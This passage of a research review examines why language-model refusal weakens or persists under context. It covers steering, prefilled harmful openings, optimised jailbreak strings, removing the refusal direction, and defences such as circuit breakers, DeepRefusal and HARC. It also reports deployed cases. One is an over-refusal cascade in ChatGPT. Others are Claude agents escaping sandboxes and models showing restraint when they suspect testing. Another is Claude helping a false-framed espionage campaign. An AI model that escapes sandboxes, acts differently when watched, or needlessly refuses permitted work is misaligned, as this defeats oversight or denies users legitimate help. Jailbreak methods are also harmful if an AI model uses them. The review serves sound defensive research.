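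They also found 26 features that might be involved in the corrections. Setting these candidates to zero reduced successful corrections from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent of responses. Setting random features with similar activity to zero gave a rate of 4.2 per cent, a change within the margin of error. The candidates were 4.4 times as active during off-topic text as in responses without a correction, and became less active afterwards.

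This is partial evidence of resistance, because these features respond to the disturbance and the model recovers less often without them. But blocking the features removed only about a quarter of the corrections, and the model may be responding to its own strange text rather than to the altered activations.

An instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised the rate of successful corrections to 14.8 per cent. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. None of these experiments steered a model towards harmful content, so it is unknown whether a model that had begun to help with a harmful request would stop itself in the same way. If so, the same tendency could also work against steering that developers add for safety.

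In the refusal experiment by Yang and colleagues, the steered model complied with 39 to 43 per cent of requests when its original reasoning stayed in place, 70 per cent when there was no reasoning, and 94 per cent when it was free to write new reasoning under steering. They conclude that the original reasoning actively counteracts steering, but the model wrote that reasoning before steering began, so it could not have been a response to steering.

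The original reasoning supports refusal more by adding text that favours it than by counteracting the steering. The model's answer depends on both that text and the steering. This protects the model only against steering that starts after the reasoning is complete. If steering is already present when the reasoning begins, the reasoning can favour compliance instead and make refusal less likely. The comparison with no reasoning needs some caution, because answering directly is unusual for a model trained to reason first.

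Researchers can make a model refuse by clamping features, which means holding them at a chosen value. This refusal can be undone while the features barely change, so a return to normal behaviour does not prove that the model's internal state has returned to normal.

### What steering shares with prompting

Steering a model resembles prompting it in several ways. Both act through activations, and in the additive model both change the log-odds of a behaviour. Both also lead the model to write text that can keep the behaviour going.

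The results from the long conversations are one reason to doubt this. Under the system instruction, replies stayed fluent throughout, but the share that included the topic fell from 91 to 71 per cent. Under contrastive activation addition, replies kept including the topic but lost their fluency. The instruction presumably lost influence as other text accumulated, while the vector kept acting at full strength on a model already far from its normal state.

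Steering and instructions also have different strengths in single replies. Xenos and colleagues found that a short instruction was better than any steering method at getting a model to bring up a topic, in all three models they tested. Their own steering method was better than instructions at making models express emotions and personality traits and answer truthfully. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because they tuned the strength and other settings of each vector but used the same simple template for every instruction.

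Steering and instructions may work through different mechanisms even when they produce the same behaviour. Chebrolu and colleagues steered all layers of Llama at once during negotiations and found that four of six features of its wording were statistically indistinguishable from those of a model given only instructions. They suggest that both methods use similar internal pathways, but they compared only the wording, and different mechanisms can produce similar wording.

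A direct test of whether a prompt works through the steering direction is to remove that direction and see whether the prompt still has its effect. Arditi and colleagues' results suggest that it sometimes would, since safety instructions kept Llama-2 7B refusing many harmful requests after the refusal direction was removed. A vector that weakens refusal shows one way a model can lose restraint, but a conversation may weaken refusal without moving the activations along that direction.

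## Whether training can make restraint harder to shift

Researchers can use training to test explanations of why refusal fails. If they have found the weakness that a context exploits, repairing it should make refusal hold up better, including in contexts absent from the training. The methods in this section change a model's weights, whereas activation capping corrects activations while the model runs. A model that refused everything would defeat every jailbreak, so a lower rate of harmful replies means little unless researchers also measure over-refusal (refusal of harmless requests) and loss of ability at ordinary tasks.

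### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. Their simplest evidence came from base models, which have no safety training. The researchers began the reply with a refusal phrase and let the model continue. With the most effective phrase, harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent in Llama 2 7B and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent in Gemma 7B. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making such phrases likely.

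To see whether chat models had learned this shortcut, the researchers compared the chat models' predictions with those of the base models at each token of a harmful answer. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

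Suppose the first token of a harmful reply has a probability of 0.5, and the rest has a probability of 0.2 once that token is there, so the whole reply has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If training cuts only the first token's probability, to 0.001, the whole reply becomes 500 times rarer. But if something else supplies the first token, the probability of the rest is still 0.2. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of harmful answers, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 42 per cent of the time.

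They repaired the weakness with 256 training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. Ordinary training data rarely contain such text because people don't naturally write it. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies before and after this training. The last two rows each cover two sets of requests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42 | 3 |
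| First 40 tokens supplied | 57 | 5 |
| Optimised strings | 37 and 66 | 18 and 19 |
| Varied sampling settings | 55 and 84 | 11 and 1 |

The first two tests closely resemble the training, which used openings of up to 100 tokens. The other two were new to the model, and optimised strings still worked nearly one time in five. Helpfulness fell slightly, with a judge preferring the model's answers to those of a reference model in 49.5 per cent of cases, down from 51.8.

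A second experiment tested whether protecting the first few tokens during further training would preserve refusal, as it should if refusal depends on them. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies in 89 per cent of cases. When the researchers strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning, it did so in 5 per cent.

These results come from an early generation of chat models. Later work has narrowed the claim: shallow training is a weakness, but repairing it leaves others in place. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four newer and older models on the same refusal data with and without harmful openings. Adding the openings cut the success rate of attacks that supply such openings from between 10 and 91 per cent to at most 3 per cent. But it had no consistent effect on harmful requests disguised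 as computer code, which were absent from the training data. The success rate of these requests fell from 59 to 47 per cent in Llama 3 8B, rose from 78 to 93 per cent in Mistral 7B, and stayed at 74 per cent in Gemma 7B.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts the diagnosis but proposes a different remedy. It keeps the safety decision early and replaces the refusal phrase with an explicit assessment, the outcome of which determines the rest of the reply. Training changes the model's predictions throughout this assessment, most strongly near the decision and less afterwards. This pattern doesn't measure how well the model withstands an attack.

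### Making harmful states unusable

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training leaves a model's harmful internal states intact, so any context that gets past refusal can still reach them. Circuit-breaker training changes those states so that they no longer support a harmful answer, even when refusal has failed.

The method compares the activation *h* in the original model with the activation *h′* in the model under training. On harmful text it minimises

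max(0, cosine similarity of h and h′)

and on ordinary text it minimises the distance between *h* and *h′*. The first quantity reaches zero when the two activations are at right angles. In two dimensions, for example, (3, 4) could become (4, −3). A model in such a state often produces incoherent text instead of a clear refusal.

Across ten tests, nine of them attacks, the average success rate fell from 38 to 4 per cent in Llama 3 8B and from 77 to 10 per cent in Mistral 7B. The training included none of these attacks, though the researchers tuned the method on attack examples from a validation set. Scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1 per cent. Llama's refusal rate on ordinary user requests rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent, and Mistral's from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent. When the researchers trained on a single category of harm, protection against other categories depended on how closely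 they resembled it.

Much of the benefit of circuit breakers seems to come from being able to recognise harmful states, whether or not training makes those states unusable. Zou and colleagues trained a probe on the same data to stop the reply whenever it detected a harmful state. At about the same rate of over-refusal, attacks on Llama succeeded in 7 per cent of cases with the probe and 3 per cent with circuit breakers. For Mistral, the figures were 14 and 11 per cent. The attackers did not try to evade the probe, however, so this test may overstate how well it works.

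Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations, and the protection did not fully carry over to longer ones. The hardened model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested with gradual escalation was a circuit-breaker model, and automated escalation succeeded only slightly less often against it than against the original. Their probe suggested that the model's states in these conversations don't resemble the harmful states in the training data, which would leave the circuit breaker with nothing to act on. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) adds that the original tests may have overestimated robustness against attackers with access to a model's internals.

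### Training with a disturbed refusal signal

DeepRefusal, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, makes the model practise refusing while its refusal signal is impaired. They first find a refusal direction by difference in means. During training they then remove it at random places in the model:

h′ = h − Q × M × (r · h) r

Here *r* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. *Q* sets whether to intervene at a layer, and *M* sets whether to intervene at a token. Each is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the formula removes the direction from about a quarter of the activations, and the model must still refuse. The training also includes harmful openings like those of Qi and colleagues.

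Xie and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately in Llama 3 8B. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after each kind of training.

| Refusal training with | Opening supplied | Refusal direction removed | Optimised strings | Requests disguised as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ingredient | 83 | 84 | 62 | 59 |
| Harmful openings | 3 | 78 | 50 | 47 |
| Random removal of the direction | 84 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
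| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |

Shallow training and a fragile refusal signal appear to be separate weaknesses, because each ingredient repaired the one it imitated and had almost no effect on the other. Only training that included both made successful attacks with optimised strings rare, which suggests that these strings can exploit either weakness. The code column shows that protection extended to a form of context absent from training, and most of that protection came from removing the direction.

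The protection varied between models. DeepRefusal reduced the success rate of requests disguised as code to zero in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, but only from 87 to 74 per cent in Mistral 7B. In Llama 2, removing a freshly computed refusal direction still bypassed refusal in 37 per cent of cases. Harmful requests in five other languages succeeded at most 6 per cent of the time in any of the four models. The tests did not include long conversations.

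Performance fell more than the researchers' phrase "minimal performance degradation" suggests. In Llama 3, general knowledge barely changed and the school mathematics score fell from 75 to 72 per cent, but the conversation quality rating fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Plain refusal training accounted for much of that drop, lowering the rating to 6.27. Over-refusal was 29 per cent in Llama 3, 22 per cent in Llama 2, 9 per cent in Mistral and 31 per cent in Gemma. Xie and colleagues give no over-refusal figures for the original models, so the size of any increase is unknown. The test questions also came from the same two collections as some of the training examples, which probably made the results look better.

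Over-refusal rose when training disturbed the signal more often. In Llama 3 it was 20 per cent with no disturbance, 29 per cent at the chosen probability of 0.5, and 50 per cent at a probability of 1. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that strengthening refusal also makes models refuse more harmless requests.

Xie and colleagues say that the model learns to rebuild its refusal mechanism. A simpler possibility is that training stores refusal in several places, so the model can still refuse after losing one direction. Their results fit both accounts. In Llama 3, the trained model also withstood the removal of other refusal directions, including some found with Wollschläger and colleagues' optimisation method. Only rebuilding would count as resistance, because redundant storage would preserve refusal without the model responding to the disturbance.

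### Linking recognition of harm to refusal

A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing even when the model still recognizes the request as harmful. In *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by training a model so that its harmfulness and refusal directions become active together.

They first measured the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B under three kinds of jailbreak. Prompts that assigned a persona weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Rewritten requests weakened the harm signal while the refusal direction stayed active, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this direction alone determines whether the model refuses. Requests disguised as code weakened both signals. Once the model had begun a harmful reply, both signals were strong again for persona prompts and rewritten requests, and moderate for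 code. In Qwen-2.5-7B, persona prompts and rewritten requests differed less clearly.

This led the researchers to train at two positions, the prompt and the reply. For a harmful prompt, the training minimises

max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

where *a* is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token of the user's message and the harmfulness direction, *b* is the similarity between the activation at an assistant-start token and the refusal direction, and *m* is a target of 0.5. For a harmless prompt, it minimises max(0, a) + max(0, b), so that neither direction is active. The same formulas apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, with directions computed from replies. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its predictions on harmless requests close to the original ones.

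Suppose a harmful prompt gives a harm signal of a = 0.4 and a refusal signal of b = 0.1. These fall short of 0.5 by 0.1 and 0.4, so the sum is 0.5, mostly because the refusal signal is weak. If training raises both values to 0.5, the sum is zero, whether or not the harm signal causes the refusal signal. Training on this formula therefore strengthens both signals without directly making one depend on the other. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling arises indirectly. After training, the two directions were more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them.

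The main tests used four kinds of jailbreak, none of which appeared in the training data. A judge model scored each reply from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. Their "attack success rate" is therefore the average degree of compliance, not the share of attacks that succeed. For example, if every reply were a general remark scored 2, the rate would be 0.25. Over-refusal is the percentage of requests that the model refused in a set of harmless requests that look dangerous.

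| Added training or steering | Harm, Llama | Harm, Qwen | Over-refusal, Llama | Over-refusal, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.63 | 11 | 9 |
| Refusal examples | 0.16 | 0.26 | 24 | 34 |
| Preference training | 0.07 | 0.32 | 49 | 17 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.12 | 0.51 | 11 | 6 |
| RepBend | 0.08 | 0.02 | 88 | 100 |
| Conditional steering | 0.36 | 0.59 | 28 | 13 |
| HARC | 0.09 | 0.13 | 4 | 3 |

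RepBend, another method that reshapes activations, had the lowest harm score in Qwen because the model refused every harmless request too. HARC best balanced reducing harm with answering harmless requests, and average scores on ability tests stayed level. Circuit breakers helped far less in Qwen than in Llama, even with longer training. The comparison is useful, but both it and the retest by Xie and colleagues come from teams with rival methods.

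In versions with about 70 billion parameters, HARC reduced the harm score from 0.62 to 0.06 in Llama and from 0.52 to 0.15 in Qwen. Over-refusal rose at this size, from 2 to 7 per cent in Llama and from 3 to 15 per cent in Qwen on a second set of harmless requests.

HARC was weakest against code-disguised requests, where the score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29 in the smaller Llama. Chua and colleagues expected this, since coupling can only amplify a harm signal that already exists. Yet preference training, which uses no internal directions, lowered the same score to 0.16. A model can evidently learn to refuse such requests without the harm signal that HARC needs.

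Their tests of individual components only partly support the theory. Across three of the attacks, combining refusal examples with the term that preserves ordinary behaviour reduced Llama's harm score from 0.49 to 0.23, and adding coupling reduced it to 0.12. The same steps reduced Qwen's score from 0.63 to 0.40 and then to 0.17. Coupling accounted for about 30 per cent of the improvement in Llama and half in Qwen.

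On code, coupling at both positions did no better than coupling at one. Llama scored 0.27 with coupling only at the prompt, 0.22 with coupling only in the reply and 0.29 with both. Using both should have helped most with code, because the harm signal there appears mainly during the reply, but its advantage was lower over-refusal. These differences are small and each partial version was trained only once, so the order may be due to chance. Still, the results don't show that robustness requires coupling at both positions.

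Someone who can retrain the model can also undo HARC easily. Retraining on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama to its original behaviour, compared with about 400 for circuit breakers. The researchers attribute this to how narrowly HARC changes the model, which they say is also why it has few side effects. They did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the method, or gradual escalation, where the harm signal may be missing from the reply as well.

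### What a better score can confirm

Any of these methods could improve a score for reasons unrelated to its explanation of why restraint fails. Further training on harmful requests makes refusal more likely in general, and training on plain refusal examples alone cut the harm score by more than half in both of the smaller models that Chua and colleagues tested. Each method should therefore be compared with a model that received the same data without the proposed repair. By that standard, the separate tests of DeepRefusal's components are the strongest evidence here, because the results matched the theory's predictions about which attacks would stop working and which would not.

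Circuit breakers may work poorly in multi-turn conversations because harmful states differ there, or because the training examples were all single exchanges. Training a second version on conversations would help separate these explanations. If that version also failed, there would be reason to doubt that there is a common harmful state that training can disable.

Researchers could test HARC's mechanism directly by weakening the harmfulness direction at the user's message in the trained model, then measuring both the refusal signal and refusal itself. If training has linked that direction to refusal, both should fall more than in a model trained on the same data without coupling. Higher refusal rates alone cannot show this link, because a model that had only learned a stronger tendency to refuse would also have them.

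Tests with fixed prompts also don't show how a trained model responds to more context. The safety training that Anil and colleagues studied only delayed many-shot jailbreaks, and the same could be true of these methods. To find out, researchers would have to lengthen the context step by step and compare how quickly refusal weakens with and without the repair.

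## What has been seen in deployed systems

ChatGPT and Claude are products that combine a model with other software, which may add instructions, check the request, block the reply or pass the question to a different model. Reports from such products therefore show what happens to users, but rarely which part of the system caused it.

### Long conversations in ChatGPT

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

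This agrees with controlled tests in which replies became less safe over long conversations. But OpenAI did not give a failure rate, and it did not say how long a conversation has to be before this happens or what changes inside the model.

The same statement described a second kind of failure, in which the classifiers that automatically block rule-breaking replies sometimes rate harmful content as less serious than it is. Harmful text reaches a user only if the model writes it and the classifier misses it. Suppose the model writes a harmful reply in 4 per cent of long conversations and the classifier misses a quarter of these. Users then see harmful text in 1 per cent of these conversations. That figure would double if the model wrote twice as many harmful replies or if the classifier missed half of them, and an outside observer could not tell which had happened.

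OpenAI then changed several parts of the product. In September 2025, it announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch to another model is temporary and happens message by message. If ChatGPT becomes more careful halfway through a chat, the user may therefore be talking to a different model.

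In October 2025 OpenAI also updated the default model itself. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on difficult test conversations. Other models graded the replies, and the table gives the percentage that contained no disallowed content.

| Test | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 50.7 | 97.6 |
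| Self-harm instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 78.2 | 83.4 |
| Extremism | 93.3 | 92.5 |

The first two tests were new, and OpenAI had built them around cases where its existing models did not give ideal responses. Some of the large gain may come from that choice, since those models will score low on cases selected for their failures. On the 11 older tests, the change ranged from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 13. These scores also don't measure over-refusal.

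According to OpenAI's original GPT-5 system card, conversations in this group of tests have many turns. The scores combine early and late turns, so they don't show whether safety declines as a conversation gets longer. To test that, OpenAI wrote a separate set of long conversations that it expected to cause failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on them.

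It is unclear whether the 95 per cent figure refers to replies or conversations. The difference is large, because if 5 per cent of replies failed independently, most 50-reply conversations would contain a failure. OpenAI stresses that error rates on its difficult tests do not represent ordinary use.

In May 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT again, training it to use earlier signs of danger when it interprets a later request. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a relative improvement of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90.

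The update also introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that a separate model writes in rare, high-risk cases. ChatGPT can use them in later chats for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, the update improved safe responses by 39 per cent for self-harm and 52 per cent for harm to others. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

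These summaries make persistence harder to test, because a new chat may no longer be a clean baseline. If ChatGPT carries over a note, the new chat can start with more restraint even though the model's weights are the same and the user hasn't typed anything yet.

### When one refusal leads to others

Context can also increase restraint without anyone intending it. DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, ran 40 chats by hand on the ChatGPT website in November 2025, when the system identified itself as GPT-5.1. Thirty began with a request to remove the text from a watermarked property-listing photograph, which ChatGPT refused to do. DeVilling then asked for a new picture of the room that did not copy the photograph, and ChatGPT refused that too.

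DeVilling then made the same five harmless requests in every chat. The ten control chats contained only these requests. The table shows how many times ChatGPT refused.

| Request | After the earlier refusals | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a kitchen | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Picture of a bedroom | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Abstract pattern | 28 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Picture of a coffee cup | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
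| Short computer program | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

In total, ChatGPT refused 116 of 120 image requests after the earlier refusals and none of 40 in the controls. Requests in the same chat are not independent, so 120 overstates the evidence, but counting by chat leads to the same conclusion. The four it fulfilled came in four different chats, so ChatGPT refused at least three of the four requests in each of the 30 chats.

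The effect is therefore real for this product at that time, but its cause is uncertain. The controls had no uploaded image, so the upload alone might have caused some of the refusals. A better control would have started with an ordinary photograph and a permitted edit. The trigger also had two steps, and DeVilling did not test whether the first refusal alone would have produced the effect.

DeVilling reports that refusals did not become less frequent over roughly ten minutes. This part of the study is less reliable because the counts for the three time periods add up to 117 refusals instead of 116. The counts also cover all 120 requests, even though DeVilling did not record times systematically in the first 20 chats.

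In 13 of the 30 chats, ChatGPT attributed the refusals to the earlier requests. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT could have inferred this from the conversation without any information about why the software had blocked an image.

DeVilling proposes two explanations. The product may mark the whole chat after a copyright refusal and then block every image, or it may pass the conversation to an image filter that confuses the new request with the old one. The four successes fit the second explanation slightly better, since marking the chat should block every image. Alternatively, the language model's earlier refusals may make it more likely to refuse again, as Li, Zhang and colleagues observed in experiments. The program requests succeeded every time, which suggests a cause specific to images, but that cause could still lie in the language model.

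The shift lasted throughout the chat and carried over to unrelated pictures but not to code. Starting a new chat reversed it, but DeVilling did not test whether asking ChatGPT to ignore the photograph would do the same.

### False framing in an espionage campaign

The clearest case of deliberate misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described in November 2025. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The group used Claude as an agent to try to break into about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The operators claimed to be doing defensive work for a legitimate security firm, and split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless.

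This differs from a jailbreak that leaves the harmful request in plain view. Security firms do test their clients' defences, so Claude may have been applying its limits correctly to false information. In that case, its representation of harm could have been weak, as sometimes happened when experimenters rewrote harmful requests persuasively. But Claude could also have represented the harm and continued anyway, as models often did under role-play. Anthropic's account describes what the operators and Claude did, which fits either explanation.

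The case also has no comparison group. Estimating how much the false framing mattered would require knowing how often Claude refused the same tasks without it and how many other people failed with a similar story.

Anyone can type that they work for a security firm, so one remedy is to check identity outside the conversation. Anthropic now does this for its most capable models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations working in these fields can apply for access to Mythos.

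### Changes between model generations

Safeguards have become harder to defeat, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system they had tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Because this measures the difficulty of defeating a whole system, the increase could come from better refusal training or from a better classifier in front of an unchanged model.

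Developers' own results show improvement too, though not with every release. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant in OpenAI's tests of jailbreak resistance, partly because the automatic grader made mistakes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests and handled unsafe ones better.

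The next version, GPT-6.2, lost some of this resistance. Its November 2026 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance", after which OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. OpenAI now tests multi-turn jailbreaks separately from fixed prompts and uses simulated hostile users to test conversations about mental health, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

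Anthropic's recent results mostly concern over-refusal by the product. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when Fable 5 launched in June, warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they took effect in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, published in September, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch but says the classifiers will still block some harmless uses. It describes the underlying model's results on standard safety tests as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

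In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks for Fable 5.2, released in November, than for Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but the drop in blocks alone could not establish this, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers missed more harmful requests.

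Anthropic also tested whether agents stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment they are not supposed to leave. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the agents could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

This looks like a large gain in self-restraint under pressure from the context. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Signs of a test are also part of the context, and a model might show more restraint when it detects them. Anthropic says this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

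### Why a product's refusals reveal little about its model

The best demonstration comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards before its release. An early version without the outside classifiers rarely refused requests in one test of biological misuse, although earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests even without classifiers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

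Every version with the full production safeguards refused in the test both before and after the repair. Someone who could test only the finished product would have seen no change, and might have concluded that the model's trained restraint had been strong all along.

The opposite mistake is possible with Fable. When its classifiers block a request, another Claude model answers instead. For Fable 5.2, this is Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity and Opus 5 in biology. In a personal blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that users thought Fable 5 had become less capable, when its weights were unchanged and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. According to the post, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 also ran on the substitute model. If so, those successes are not evidence about Fable's internal state.

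Rules about accounts have a similar effect. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people could therefore send the same conversation and get different answers. A researcher whose tests had triggered a flag could mistake the stricter boundary for an effect of the prompts.

Instructions that the user never sees can also change how restrained a model is. BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its permitted limits in 99.93 per cent of one test "without deployment safety prompts". The wording implies that the deployed model normally receives such prompts. Because these prompts are part of the context, a product test measures the combined effect of the prompts and training.

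| What the software does | What a user sees | What the user might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks the reply | A refusal | The model declined |
| A router switches models | Sudden caution or a weaker answer | The first model's behaviour shifted |
| An account rule makes refusal stricter | A request that worked before now fails | The new wording caused the refusal |
| Hidden instructions ask for restraint | Cautious replies from the first message | Training alone produced the caution |
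| A note carries over from an earlier chat | Caution in a new conversation | The model itself has changed |

Developers can find out whether the model or the surrounding software refused by running the same conversation with each safeguard switched off in turn, as the versions given to SecureBio partly allowed. This test would not show whether the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra represented the biology requests as harmful when it answered them. Only measurements of its activations could show that, and only the developer or someone it gave access to could take them.
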